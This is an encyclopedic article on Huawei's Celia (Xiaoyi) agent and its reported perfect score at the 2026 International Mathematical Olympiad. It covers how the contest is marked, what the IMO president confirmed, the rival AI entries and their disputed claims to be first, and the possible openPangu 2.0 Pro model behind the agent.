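# Huawei's Celia system and its perfect score at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad

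## The Olympiad, its marking and the assistant called Celia

In July 2026 the Chinese technology company Huawei announced that an AI system under its Celia brand had scored 42 out of 42 on the problems of the 67th International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), held that month in Shanghai. The IMO is a yearly contest for pre-university students, first held in Romania in 1959. It has six proof problems worth seven points each. Celia, known in Chinese as Xiaoyi, is the assistant on Huawei's phones and other devices, and a rival to Apple's Siri and Google Assistant.

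### The contest

Each country may send a team of six, but contestants work alone and earn individual scores. The IMO's *General Regulations* (2025) admit only students who were still at school the previous December, and for 2026 only those born on or after 1 July 2006. Contestants sit two papers on consecutive mornings, each with three problems to solve in four and a half hours. In Shanghai the papers were on 15 and 16 July, from 8:30 to 13:00. Contestants may bring pens, rulers and compasses into the exam room, but not calculators, computers, books or phones.

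The problems require proofs. Some also require an answer, such as a number or a complete list of functions with some property, but the answer earns few marks without a proof that it is correct.

All six problems are new. Participating countries submit proposals that no other competition may have used, a committee in the host country draws up a shortlist, and the Jury, made up of the team leaders, picks the six. In 2026 the leaders first saw the shortlist on 10 July, and the rules barred them from contact with their students until the second paper was over. The chosen problems came from Luxembourg, Ukraine, Russia, Switzerland, Latvia and Taiwan, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). This secrecy matters even more for an AI system than for a student, because decades of old olympiad problems are online with their solutions, and a system may have seen nearly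 all of them in training. It can reuse a familiar technique on a new problem, but it cannot reproduce a published solution, at least until people post one.

The Shanghai contest drew 666 contestants in 117 teams, both records according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). Seven contestants scored 42, according to *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, an AFP report in The Standard. The IMO scoreboard shows that three of the seven were on the winning Chinese team, two were American and one was British. The regulations limit medals to about half the field, unless two thirds of the Jury vote for more, and split them roughly 1:2:3 into gold, silver and bronze, so about one contestant in twelve wins gold. In 2026, gold required 29 points, silver 23 and bronze 16.

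### How markers arrive at a score

Every solution receives a whole number of points from zero to seven. Before the contest, the Jury approves a marking scheme for each problem. Afterwards, each team's leader and deputy mark their own students' scripts against the scheme, and coordinators provided by the host organisation mark the same scripts independently. Two coordinators then meet the team's representatives to agree on a score. If they cannot agree, the dispute goes to the coordinator in charge of that problem, then to the Chief Coordinator, and finally to the Jury. For the host country's own scripts, the leaders of the country that proposed the problem take the coordinators' place.

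A marking scheme fixes in advance which steps short of a full solution earn a point, and there are usually few of them. A contestant who guesses the right answer or settles an easy special case may get one point or none. The published scores reflect this. In the IMO tables for China and the United States and in the British results, 18 students received 108 marks, of which 79 were sevens, 20 were zeros or ones, and nine were from two to six. The three teams finished first, second and equal eighth, so sevens are more common among them than in the field as a whole, but their strength does not explain why so few marks fall from two to six.

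The awards also favour complete solutions. A contestant without a medal earns an honourable mention only by scoring the full seven points on at least one problem. In Shanghai, gold required 29 points, one more than a contestant would get for four complete solutions and nothing else. A total of 42 means that the markers deducted nothing from any of the six proofs.

None of these regulations mentions AI. A program cannot be a contestant under them, so it cannot win a medal. When a company says its system won gold, it means that the system's score would have earned a student a gold medal. How reliable such a score is depends on who marked the solutions. Official marking, in which IMO markers judge the solutions against the contest's own marking schemes, is the most reliable. A company can also hire its own graders or have another AI model grade the solutions, but those graders may be more lenient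 or may miss a gap in a proof.

### Language models, agents and proofs

The systems that now attempt IMO problems start from a language model, a program that continues text. The model reads text as tokens, each of them a word or part of a word. "Unbelievable", for instance, may break into "un", "believ" and "able", an example from the Stanford mathematician Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next:

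p(next token | all tokens so far)

The program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this, thousands of times for a long proof. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. This process does not guarantee that the text is true, and a false proof can read as smoothly as a correct one.

An agent is a language model together with the software around it, which engineers call the harness. When the model's output contains a request to run a calculation or search the literature, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. The harness can also keep notes, run several copies of the model at once and send a draft back for revision. A score therefore depends on the harness as well as the model, and the harness can make a large difference. Liu reports that on one research problem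 in algebraic groups, GPT-5.5 Pro produced a wrong proof on its own, while GPT-5.5 inside an agent called Rethlas produced a correct one in 44 minutes.

A proof can be written in natural language or in a formal language. Students at the IMO write natural-language proofs, which are ordinary mathematical prose that a person has to read and judge. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, where every definition and step follows strict rules and a small program can check them. If the check succeeds, the steps are sound, but a person still has to judge whether the formal statement expresses the original problem, and mathematicians sometimes disagree about that. Formal proofs also take a lot of work to write, and the IMO's marking schemes are made for prose.

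For proofs written in prose, an agent can use a verifier, a model that judges whether a proposed proof is correct. In Rethlas, the verifier works without the reasoning that led to the draft and returns a list of errors and gaps, with hints for repair. The first model then rewrites the proof, and the cycle repeats until the verifier finds no errors or gaps. This catches many mistakes, but the verifier is itself a language model and can miss some. Liu describes a number theory manuscript that three leading AI systems reviewed over 12 rounds without finding an error. A more specialised verification agent then found one. A proof that has passed a system's internal verifier is more likely to be right than a first draft, but it still needs an outside marker.

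All this rereading and rewriting uses test-time compute, the computation a system does while working on a problem rather than during training. A system can use more of it by reasoning at greater length, by writing many proofs in parallel and keeping the best, or by running more rounds of verification. This makes the comparison with students a loose one. A contestant works alone for nine hours in total, while a company that keeps to the same nine hours may run one copy of its model or ten thousand, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

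### AI at the Olympiad in 2024 and 2025

AI systems first reached medal level in 2024, using formal methods. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, enough for silver, but took two to three days, according to The Standard. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, and the AlphaGeometry systems combine a language model with a program that makes geometric deductions by fixed rules. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35 points, enough for gold, with systems that worked in natural language. Both systems solved the same five problems and failed on the sixth, as the programmer Willison observed. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Google DeepMind's result in a company statement quoted by Dawn (2025), whereas OpenAI had former IMO medallists grade its proofs. *AIs score top marks in mathematics* (Wilkins, 2025)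 reports that some mathematicians were wary of both results because the companies had disclosed so little about how their models worked. Perfect scores followed in 2026, and Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social network RedNote, were the first to announce theirs. AI was already producing results in research mathematics by then. In May 2026, two months before the Shanghai contest, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane.

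Contest problems suit such systems better than research does. Liu compares these problems to chess because the syllabus is fixed, every problem is known to have a solution, and there is a large archive to train on. Researchers have none of these advantages. A perfect IMO score is good evidence that a system can find and write complete proofs of a few pages, but much weaker evidence that it can solve problems that take months.

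### Celia, Xiaoyi and the competition agent

Huawei gave the name Xiaoyi to the assistant in its Chinese smart speakers in 2018. The name Celia followed in the spring of 2020, after the trade conflict between China and the United States had left Huawei's new phones without Google's services, including Google Assistant. Android Authority (2020) reported at the launch that Alex Huang, a director of Huawei's consumer division in France, had already described Celia to the French press as the global version of Xiaoyi.

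Huawei's *Meet Celia, Your Personal Voice Assistant* presents Celia as a tool for everyday tasks. Users say "Hey Celia" or hold down the power button for a second, then ask it to set an alarm, send a message, translate a menu or identify a flower through the camera. In China, where it is called Xiaoyi, the assistant has since taken on a larger role. Huawei released a test version of its operating system HarmonyOS 7 to developers in June 2026, a month before the Olympiad, and China Daily's *Huawei pioneers fully integrated AI smartphone operating system* (2026) described an upgraded Xiaoyi as the core of a system that Huawei had rebuilt around agents. According to ITBear's *华为小艺斩获IMO2026满分金牌 彰显AI在复杂数学求解领域新突破* (2026), Xiaoyi works out what a user wants, finds a matching service in a library of "skills" and runs it on a suitable device, such as a phone, tablet, car or watch.

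The names 小艺 (Xiaoyi) and Celia still refer to the same thing. Huawei also entered an AI system in the theory paper of the 2026 International Physics Olympiad, and 千龙网's *华为小艺在国际物理奥赛 IPhO 2026高分超出理论金牌线，展现硬核物理推理实力* (2026) printed the organisers' congratulations in Chinese and English. The English text uses "Celia" where the Chinese uses 小艺.

Huawei used a longer name for its mathematics entry, 华为小艺AI竞赛Agent ("Huawei Xiaoyi AI competition agent"), which appears in 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), a Chinese press text of 21 July. English-language reports shortened this to "Celia", the name of the assistant on customers' phones, but there is reason to doubt that the phone assistant solved the six problems. *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site IT168, describes the entry as an agent system specially tuned for competitions,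 not a general-purpose model. This fits the physics announcement of 30 July, which said that the technology behind that result would reach users gradually through later updates of the Xiaoyi app. If the same held for the mathematics system, a phone owner who gave Celia one of the Shanghai problems that month would have been using a different program.

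## What Huawei announced and what the IMO president confirmed

Huawei's result became public between 21 and 23 July 2026 through a few short texts, most of which originated with the company. The strongest evidence for the score is one congratulatory sentence from IMO president Gregor Dolinar.

### The announcement

The earliest dated report appeared at 22:33 on 21 July, which the Australian Maths Trust lists as the last day of the Olympiad. It ran on the home-appliance pages of 中华网, a Chinese news portal, under a headline announcing the world's first perfect score by an agent on the IMO problems. The portal named no author, credited the item to 财讯网, a financial news site, and added a standard warning against using it as a basis for buying or selling.

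According to the item, the IMO specially invited Huawei's competition agent, the agent competed on two consecutive days, its work went through "strict review" (严格评审), and it won gold with full marks. 中华网 did not give the dates, which were presumably the exam days, 15 and 16 July. It also did not say who reviewed the work.

Huawei's own post followed on Wednesday 22 July, from its device cloud service account (华为终端云服务). Its wording comes second-hand, from a summary by the Chinese technology site CNMO that ITBear reproduced. Huawei announced that Xiaoyi had won IMO gold with 42 points, and that this reflected the abilities of the "Xiaoyi agent system" in algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics. The 中华网 item has almost the same sentence about the four fields, so Huawei probably supplied the text for both, and they should count as one source. However, 中华网 named the competition agent,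 whereas in CNMO's summary Huawei credited Xiaoyi.

On the same afternoon, 钟 also relayed Huawei's claim that parts of the agent's technology were already being tested in tutoring and scientific computing, but gave no details of the tests.

The French news agency AFP brought the story to English-language readers on 23 July in *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026). GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* (2026) is the same report in full. AFP covered Huawei together with Xiaohongshu, the company behind RedNote. It presented both perfect scores as the companies' own claims and quoted no IMO official on either. Its one quotation from Huawei, that Celia had shown "comprehensive problem-solving capabilities" in several fields, matches the Chinese post and is probably a translation of it.

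Huawei does not appear to have published its six solutions or, apart from the post, any page of its own about the entry. By contrast, Google DeepMind put its 2025 solutions online, RedNote has posted at least its proof for Problem 3, and NVIDIA, which also had an official entry in 2026, released every proof it submitted. Any mathematician can check those proofs for gaps that the markers missed. Nobody outside Huawei can do this for its proofs, so they have to rely on the marking.

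### Dolinar's congratulation

中华网 printed Dolinar's message in English. After "Congratulations!", it reads, "The solutions from HUAWEI have achieved a perfect score of 42 points", and then specifies the problems of the 67th IMO.

Dolinar confirmed the total score and named Huawei as the company whose solutions earned it. He did not mention Celia, an agent or AI, so the claim that the competition agent wrote the solutions comes from Huawei, not the IMO. The word "gold" also comes from Huawei, as Dolinar referred only to a score on the problems.

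He also did not say what method Huawei used, how much compute or time it took, or whether anyone helped. He probably left most of this out because the IMO has no way to know it. Markers see only a written proof, which can look the same even if an engineer suggested the key construction or the system discarded a thousand failed attempts first. The organisers do know when they handed out the problems and received the solutions, and they would presumably have refused a late entry. But the computation and any human help take place on the company's side, so the organisers have to take its word unless they send someone to watch. There is no report that they sent anyone in 2026.

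Dolinar had described this limit in 2025, when AI companies first reached gold-level scores. He said that the IMO could not validate their methods or the amount of compute they had used. He still confirmed Google DeepMind's 35 points, since whether a proof is correct does not depend on how it was produced. Nothing suggests that the IMO had found a way to inspect the companies' systems by 2026, so his caution should apply to Huawei's score as well.

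His message about Google was more detailed than the one about Huawei. Google DeepMind (2025) quoted him as calling 35 points "a gold medal score" and the solutions "astonishing in many respects", and as saying that IMO graders had found them clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. The published message to Huawei does not mention graders, so it does not prove by itself that IMO markers assessed Huawei's solutions against the official marking schemes. They very likely did, because the president would have little basis for stating an exact score unless his own markers had arrived at it, and IMO markers assessed the other official AI entries that year.

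Another reason for some caution is that the message became public through a press text, not an IMO announcement. The 2025 confirmation also came out through the company concerned. A false quotation from a named official about an event that had just taken place in Shanghai would have been easy to expose, and there is no sign that Dolinar objected to the quotation.

### The terms for AI entries

The IMO began officially coordinating with AI developers in 2025, according to The Express Tribune. The IMO reportedly invited several companies, including Huawei, to that year's contest in Australia, but an invitation does not show that Huawei submitted anything. Google DeepMind said it was part of an "inaugural cohort" whose solutions IMO coordinators graded by the same criteria as the students'.

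The Express Tribune reported that the organisers also asked the companies whose results they had certified to wait until 28 July to publish. OpenAI, which had arranged its own grading, announced its score before Google did, and the timing caused some friction. In remarks that Willison collected, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that his company had waited because the IMO Board had asked all AI labs to hold their results until independent experts had verified them and the students had received the recognition they deserved. Google then got permission to publish early and did so on 21 July. OpenAI's Noam Brown said that his company had spoken with the IMO's side before it shared anything.

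The terms for 2026 are only partly public, mostly through other entrants' descriptions, and no list of the companies the IMO invited is known. Huawei had a "special invitation", but it was one of at least three companies with official entries, along with RedNote and NVIDIA.

The fullest description of the procedure comes from the Chinese AI outlet QbitAI, in 网易's *小红书大模型IMO满分夺金，第三题解法让冠军选手直呼优雅* (2026), an article about RedNote's result. On each exam day, the AI teams received that day's three problems only after the students had finished. Each system read the problems in English and wrote its proofs, which the team had to return as a PDF by a deadline. Staff could keep the system running but do nothing else. IMO markers from several countries then assessed the proofs by the official standards. AFP described the handover and deadline in the same way and quoted RedNote as saying the rules "strictly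 prohibited" any human intervention. This was a condition of entry, and it does not show whether or how the organisers checked that teams complied.

Neither QbitAI nor AFP gave the length of the time limit. The best evidence for it is NVIDIA's paper *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which describes two sessions of four and a half hours, the same as the students had, and refers to a "4.5-hour competition deadline". The paper does not say whether the organisers imposed this deadline or NVIDIA chose it, but the results for Problem 6 suggest that the organisers imposed it. The official markers gave NVIDIA's submitted solution one point. NVIDIA let its system run past the deadline, and after 8 hours and 25 minutes it had found a better solution, to which independent mathematicians unofficially gave four points. If NVIDIA could have set its own deadline, it would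 have had good reason to wait for the better solution. Instead, it kept its official total of 30 and reported the later solution separately.

If the organisers did impose the limit on NVIDIA, they very probably imposed it on Huawei too, since it would be odd to give invited companies different deadlines for the same problems. The limit would also match 2025, when Google's system had four and a half hours. This is an inference, because no published source gives a deadline for Huawei or the times when it received the problems and sent back its solutions.

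Such a limit would not have restricted computation. A student who divides the session evenly has 90 minutes for each problem. NVIDIA's system worked on all three problems at once, so it could spend the full four and a half hours on each. Over the two sessions it used about 4,800 GPU-hours, which would take a single GPU more than six months. The published terms did not cap compute, so Huawei could have used far less than NVIDIA or far more.

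The terms were also looser on tools than the students' rules. RedNote's system ran Python code while it worked, whereas contestants may not bring even a calculator. This difference is relevant to Huawei, which lists coordinating tools among its system's strengths.

Internet access is a more serious concern because 666 students had already seen the problems by the time the AI teams received them, and people often post solutions to IMO problems within hours of the exam. A system that could search the web during its session might have found one. NVIDIA ruled this out for its own entry by running the system offline, but it is unclear whether the organisers required every team to do so. There is no evidence that Huawei's agent looked anything up, but nobody has publicly stated that it couldn't have.

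No embargo date for the 2026 announcements is known. The Olympiad ended on Monday 20 July, according to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026), a South China Morning Post report. The earliest dated reports about Huawei and RedNote came out one and two days later. This timing would fit a request, like the one in 2025, to delay announcements until the students had received their medals, but it does not prove that the IMO made one.

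The documented terms of Huawei's participation are an invitation, two days of competition and a review by people it has not named. It is reasonable to assume that the general conditions also applied: Huawei would receive the problems only after the students' exam, work to a deadline without human intervention, and have its answers marked by the IMO. AFP described the late handover and the deadline as applying to technology firms in general. Huawei has not disclosed its hardware, its total compute, its use of the internet or the role of its staff during the two sessions.

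### Huawei, RedNote and the claim to be first

RedNote's model, dots-note-3.0, also scored 42. According to Chen, it is the lightest of three models in the company's dots3 family. *AI首次拿下IMO官方满分金牌，背后藏着一套自我纠错机制* (2026), from the Chinese AI outlet 机器之心, reported that all six of its solutions received seven points. It also reported that the system worked in natural language, without Lean, and wrote, checked and revised its proofs in repeated rounds.

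RedNote also gave outsiders more to examine. In QbitAI's article, two gold medallists of the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad praised RedNote's solution to Problem 3. On 14 August, RedNote released a model called dots3-note preview for anyone to download. It has 280 billion parameters, with 16 billion active for any one token, according to 字母榜's *全球首个IMO满分AI，正在研究怎么帮你搞装修、办婚礼* (2026). 字母榜 describes it as part of the same series as the IMO entry, so it may not be the model that scored 42.

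The press divided over which company had been first, and often credited one as though the other did not exist.

| Published in 2026 (China time) | Source | Who was first, and at what |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July, 22:33 | 中华网 | Huawei: first agent with full marks |
| 22 July, 10:06 | 网易 | RedNote: first full marks under official marking |
| 22 July, 14:12 | 钟 | Huawei: first agent with full marks, and ahead of other AI companies |
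| 22 July, 20:30 | Chen | RedNote: first AI model with a perfect score |
| 23 July | GMA News | Huawei and RedNote: first AI labs to announce their scores |
| 3 August | 机器之心 | RedNote: first AI model with full marks from official marking |
| 14 August | 字母榜 | RedNote: first perfect score by an AI in the history of official marking |

Part of the disagreement is about words. Huawei's supporters call its system the first agent to get full marks, and RedNote's call theirs the first model. But QbitAI reported that RedNote's system, dots-note-3.0, also ran as an agent, combining reasoning in prose with Python code. The cycle of writing, checking and revising that 机器之心 described is typical of agents. The word "agent" therefore applies to RedNote's system as much as to Huawei's, and does not set Huawei's result apart.

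The phrase "first language model" has a similar problem. Huawei has not said which model its agent uses, but an agent of this kind needs a language model to write its proofs, so Huawei's 42 points almost certainly came from a language model too.

In the statement that AFP quoted, RedNote claimed only that its model was the first of its kind to earn full marks from the IMO's markers. That fits what is known of 2025, when Google's officially marked score was 35, and it would remain true if Huawei had matched RedNote in the same week. QbitAI went further, calling dots-note-3.0 the first Chinese large model to receive official certification at gold level and the second in the world after Google's Gemini. This count leaves out Huawei. It would be right if Huawei's agent did not count as a large model or if Huawei's score were unofficial, though Dolinar's message makes an unofficial score unlikely.

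中华网's press report on Huawei appeared eleven and a half hours before QbitAI's on RedNote. The order of the companies' own announcements is less clear. Huawei posted its announcement on 22 July, but AFP dated RedNote's statement only to "this week", so it could have come before or after Huawei's. AFP reasonably treated the two companies together as the first to announce.

Zhong made the strongest claim for Huawei, that it had reached full marks before the other AI companies, but gave no time or date for any rival's result. The claim can't be tested without knowing when the markers settled the last of each company's six scores, which neither the companies nor the IMO have published. On the public evidence, Huawei and RedNote share first place. Both entries answered the same problems in the same week, and if the markers did finish with one before the other, the order would depend on the marking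 timetable and not on which system solved the problems sooner.

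## What is known of the system, its model and its team

Huawei's public explanation of how its system solved the six problems is half a sentence long. The press text that 中华网 ran on 21 July credits the company with breakthroughs in modelling complex problems, long-range reasoning, coordinating tools and strict verification. Almost any agent that writes olympiad proofs does all four in some form, so the list rules out very few designs. An article on the Chinese technology site IT168 and Huawei's later account of a physics result add some detail, but neither identifies the language model or names a researcher.

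### The four strengths

Modeling a problem means restating it in a form that is easier to work with. For example, a student who assigns coordinates to the corners of a triangle can replace "these lines are perpendicular" with an equation. More specifically, 钟 reported in the IT168 article that the agent converts each problem from natural language into a "formal representation" (形式化表示). That could mean a statement in Lean, a set of equations for an algebra program, or just an orderly list of what is given and what needs proof. Of these, only a statement in Lean would let a computer check the whole proof.

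Using Lean would also carry a risk, because a problem can be mistranslated without anyone noticing. For example, 2 − 3 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a careless translation of a problem about differences can produce a statement that is easier than the original, or false. A system could then give a valid proof of the wrong statement. Huawei has not disclosed whether it used Lean or how it checked any translations.

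Long-range reasoning is the ability to build a long argument without going wrong partway, which is hard because small error rates add up. If each step of a proof is correct with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that all n steps are correct is

pⁿ

If errors are independent, a proof of 100 steps, each 99% likely to be right, has only a 37% chance of being right throughout. 钟 described a reasoning engine that checks its intermediate results. If such checks caught and repaired nine errors out of ten, each step would be right 99.9% of the time and the whole proof about 90% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, since a model that has misread a problem makes many related mistakes and may approve them when it checks them. Huawei has given no figures for the length of its arguments, how often the agent backtracked or how many attempts it ran in parallel.

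钟 named two tools as examples, symbolic computation and geometric drawing, so the agent may have had others, such as a proof checker or web search. A symbolic computation program does algebra exactly. It can confirm that (a + b + c)³ − a³ − b³ − c³ equals 3(a + b)(b + c)(c + a), where a language model working token by token might drop a term. A drawing program can construct an accurate figure and measure it, which shows whether three points seem to lie on a line before the agent tries to prove it. Such tools help an agent find a proof, but it still has to write one. A marker can verify the identity by expanding it, but would give no credit for saying that the points look aligned.

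Strict verification matters most for a perfect 42, because a serious gap in any of the six proofs would have lowered the score. The checker could be Lean, an algebra program, or another copy of the language model that criticises each draft, as in NVIDIA's loop of writing, checking and rewriting. Lean would be the most reliable, since an algebra program can check only the calculations and a language model sometimes approves a wrong proof. Huawei has not said which it used, how many checks a proof had to pass, or what the agent did when no draft passed.

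### IT168's account and the written proofs

钟's article uses three of Huawei's four phrases as names for three "technical systems". It does not use the fourth, strict verification, as a name, and treats checking as part of the reasoning engine. 钟's explanations of the three systems are not in Huawei's press text, and 钟 gave no source for them. 钟 cited Huawei only for the pilot uses in tutoring and scientific computing. Huawei may have briefed 钟 on the rest, or 钟 may have spelled out what such phrases usually mean, so the explanations can't be attributed to Huawei.

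The AI teams had to return written proofs as PDFs, but the system could still have used a formal representation internally. An agent could prove the result in Lean and then rewrite the proof in prose, although the prose might leave out a step that Lean had checked. It could also write in prose throughout and use Lean for a few difficult steps. In the simplest design, it would pass equations to an algebra program and never produce a formal proof.

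The simplest design is the most likely, because 钟 mentioned algebra and drawing but no proof checker, and Huawei would have had good reason to advertise it if a computer had checked all six proofs line by line. Huawei's unpublished solutions might be better evidence of the design, for example if they contained enormous expansions that nobody would attempt by hand.

### The physics result

Huawei gave a fuller description on 30 July, when it announced that Celia had scored 28.6 out of 30 on the theory paper of the 56th International Physics Olympiad (IPhO). 千龙网 took the text from a local news site, 日照新闻网. The text quotes a member of the Celia team and promotes the Celia app, so it very probably came from Huawei. More than 400 students from over 90 countries took part in the contest. Celia answered the same theory questions, and Huawei said its score was well above the gold-medal cutoff but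 did not give the cutoff.

The paper had three long problems. One combined the balance of forces in a fluid with relativistic scattering, and another was about repeated reflections in an optical system. The third, on magnetic refrigeration, required a proof of a Maxwell relation (an identity between thermodynamic quantities) and an integral giving the cooling time.

Huawei attributed the score to three techniques. Celia turns diagrams into conditions it can calculate with. It checks each step of a derivation and goes back when it finds a contradiction, and it uses symbolic computation for the algebra. The last two techniques closely match what 钟 had reported about the mathematics entry.

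| | Mathematics, Huawei's text in 中华网 | Mathematics, 钟 | Physics, Huawei's text in 千龙网 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking in the problem | Modelling complex problems | Translation into a formal representation | Reading diagrams and extracting physical conditions |
| Reasoning | Long-range reasoning | Derivations of many steps | Chains of many steps, with planning |
| Checking | Strict verification | Going back over intermediate results | Checking each step and backtracking on a contradiction |
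| Tools | Coordinating tools | Symbolic computation, geometric drawing | Symbolic computation |

The match makes it somewhat more likely that 钟's details came from Huawei, but it is only indirect evidence about the mathematics entry. The physics text credits Celia and its "agentic system" and never mentions the competition agent, so the two entries may have used different models or harnesses. Many other agents also check their steps and call an algebra program, so the two descriptions could match on both points even if they describe different systems.

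The two contests also make different demands. IMO problems are usually stated in words alone, so the ability to read diagrams would have helped little in Shanghai. Symbolic computation is central to a physics exam full of series expansions and integrals, but helps much less with a combinatorics proof. Answers are also easier to check in physics, because a formula must be wrong if it has the wrong units or gives nonsense when a mass goes to zero. When an IMO problem begins "prove that", the conclusion is already known to be true, so checking it can't reveal an error in the argument.

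Huawei overstates at least one of the techniques. It says symbolic computation guarantees results with "zero error" (零误差), yet Celia lost 1.4 points. The lost points may have had nothing to do with algebra, but they show that the system as a whole made mistakes or left something out.

A high physics score also does not require an elaborate system. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (Huang, 2026) describes a simple agent, built around Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, that scored full marks in all five runs on the 2025 theory exam. Huang cautioned that the model came out after that contest, so the problems might have been in its training data. This concern applies less to Celia's 2026 result because the exam was new. But Huang's agent shows that a strong general model may need only a little help on such an exam, so Celia's physics score is weak evidence of how much the harness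 contributed to its success.

### The unconfirmed link to openPangu 2.0 Pro

According to Daily News' *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score*, a short item on a news-summary site, the agent uses openPangu 2.0 Pro, a Huawei language model with 505 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active for any one token. Huawei optimised the model for Ascend, its own line of AI chips. Daily News' *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Exceeds Gold Medal Line in Physics Olympiad Exam* also links the model to the physics result. Neither item cites a source for its claim.

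All the technical details in the two items had been public since 12 June, when Richard Yu (Yu Chengdong), the chairman of Huawei's device business, launched openPangu 2.0 at the company's developer conference. IT之家's *华为余承东发布开源盘古2.0模型，月底陆续开源7大组件* (2026) reported the same parameter counts from the launch, along with Huawei's claim that a single Ascend card could process twice as many tokens with openPangu 2.0 as with other leading open models. The physics item repeats this claim. Daily News could have written both items from the Olympiad announcements and the launch coverage, without knowing what Huawei had entered.

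The link is still plausible. The model existed a month before the Olympiad, and Yu presented it as well suited to agents in HarmonyOS, the operating system that has Celia at its core. The same business makes the devices that Celia runs on.

Huawei's silence about the IMO when it released the model publicly counts against the link. The company published the weights and basic code of 2.0 Pro, along with a technical report, on 31 July, ten days after news of the perfect score, when mentioning the IMO would have been excellent publicity. Neither 凤凰网科技's *余承东说到做到* (2026) nor 智东西's *5050亿参数！余承东开源盘古新模型，“世界第一”还有些距离* (2026) mentioned the Olympiad in its coverage of the release.

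Huawei also had other models to choose from. Nine months before the Olympiad, 昇腾社区's *openPangu-Ultra-MoE-718B-V1.1今日正式开源,部署指南来啦!* (2025) announced an open model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active. The company could have used an unreleased model or trained 2.0 Pro further for the contest. 钟 reported that the entry was an agent system tuned for competitions, but the tuning may have changed the model's weights or only the software around it.

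Huawei has not confirmed any link between openPangu 2.0 Pro and the IMO. Running the public weights on the six problems could show that the model can solve them, but not that Huawei used it in Shanghai. Still, 2.0 Pro is the best-documented large model Huawei had at the time, and its design gives some idea of what the company could have used in the contest.

### How the model works

OpenPangu 2.0 Pro is a mixture of experts. An ordinary language model passes every token through all its weights. In a mixture of experts, many layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. If x is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, the router gives each expert i a score sᵢ and keeps the set S(x) of experts with the highest scores. The output is a weighted sum over the chosen experts:

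y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over i in S(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its weight, or gate. A common way to set the gates is

gᵢ(x) = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), summed over j in S(x)

which makes them add up to one. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the router keeps two. The output is then 0.73 · E₁(x) + 0.27 · E₂(x), and the other two experts do no work for this token.

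2.0 Pro activates 18 billion of its 505 billion parameters for each token, or about 3.6%. The share of experts in use is smaller still, because the 18 billion include parts of the network that every token passes through. Each token needs roughly one twenty-eighth of the arithmetic of a same-sized model with all its weights active, so a competition agent could write many more drafts with the same computation. The 718-billion-parameter model activates more than twice as many parameters, so each draft would take about twice as much computation.

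The design does not save memory in the same way, because any expert may be needed for the next token. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of 2.0 Pro take up about 1,000 gigabytes, so they must be spread over many chips.

Huawei also built the model to handle long texts, with a context window (the amount of text it can take into account at once) of 512,000 tokens. An olympiad proof takes perhaps a few thousand, so the window has room for dozens of drafts and criticism of them. Long windows normally take a lot of computation because of attention, the part of a language model in which each token draws on the earlier ones. With full attention, the last token in the window would draw on about half a million others.

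智东西 reported that 2.0 Pro avoids this by mixing two kinds of attention layer. Two thirds of the layers attend only to nearby tokens. The rest use sparse attention, which searches the whole text but draws on only the most relevant tokens. In the smaller model in the series, openPangu 2.0 Flash, the sparse layers select 2,048 tokens, less than half a percent of a full context window, according to the developer mrexodia in *openPangu-2.0-Flash-GGUF*. When working on a proof, the model can therefore still retrieve a lemma from far back in its notes, if the sparse layers select it.

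The model also has three additional prediction heads, which propose the next three tokens. The main network checks the proposed tokens together and keeps those consistent with its own predictions, which speeds up the generation of long outputs.

### Training and results

Huawei trained the model on about 34 trillion tokens in three stages, according to 智东西. The first 25 trillion taught it general knowledge and language. The next 8 trillion focused on reasoning, logic and advanced programming, and the final 1.4 trillion included long documents and records of agents at work. Huawei says it did all this pretraining on Ascend 910B chips, without any Nvidia hardware, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026). The company had already trained its 718-billion-parameter model on Ascend chips. This does not establish which chips ran the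 competition agent.

After pretraining, Huawei fine-tuned the model on examples of good answers, including quick replies and long reasoning. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Huawei trained separate specialist versions for logical reasoning, general questions, work as an agent, and programming, so that progress in one area would not damage another. Finally, it merged the specialists into one model. This model wrote its own answers, and training moved its token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist.

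In September 2026 Huawei released the reinforcement learning code. 李 (2026), in *华为盘古2.0，全栈开源*, reported that one of its typical uses is mathematical reasoning, with a method called GRPO or a close variant. GRPO has the model make a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

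Training makes attempts with a positive Aᵢ more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, Aᵢ is about +1.73 for each right attempt and about −0.58 for each wrong one. A success on a hard problem therefore counts for more than a success on a problem the model nearly always solves.

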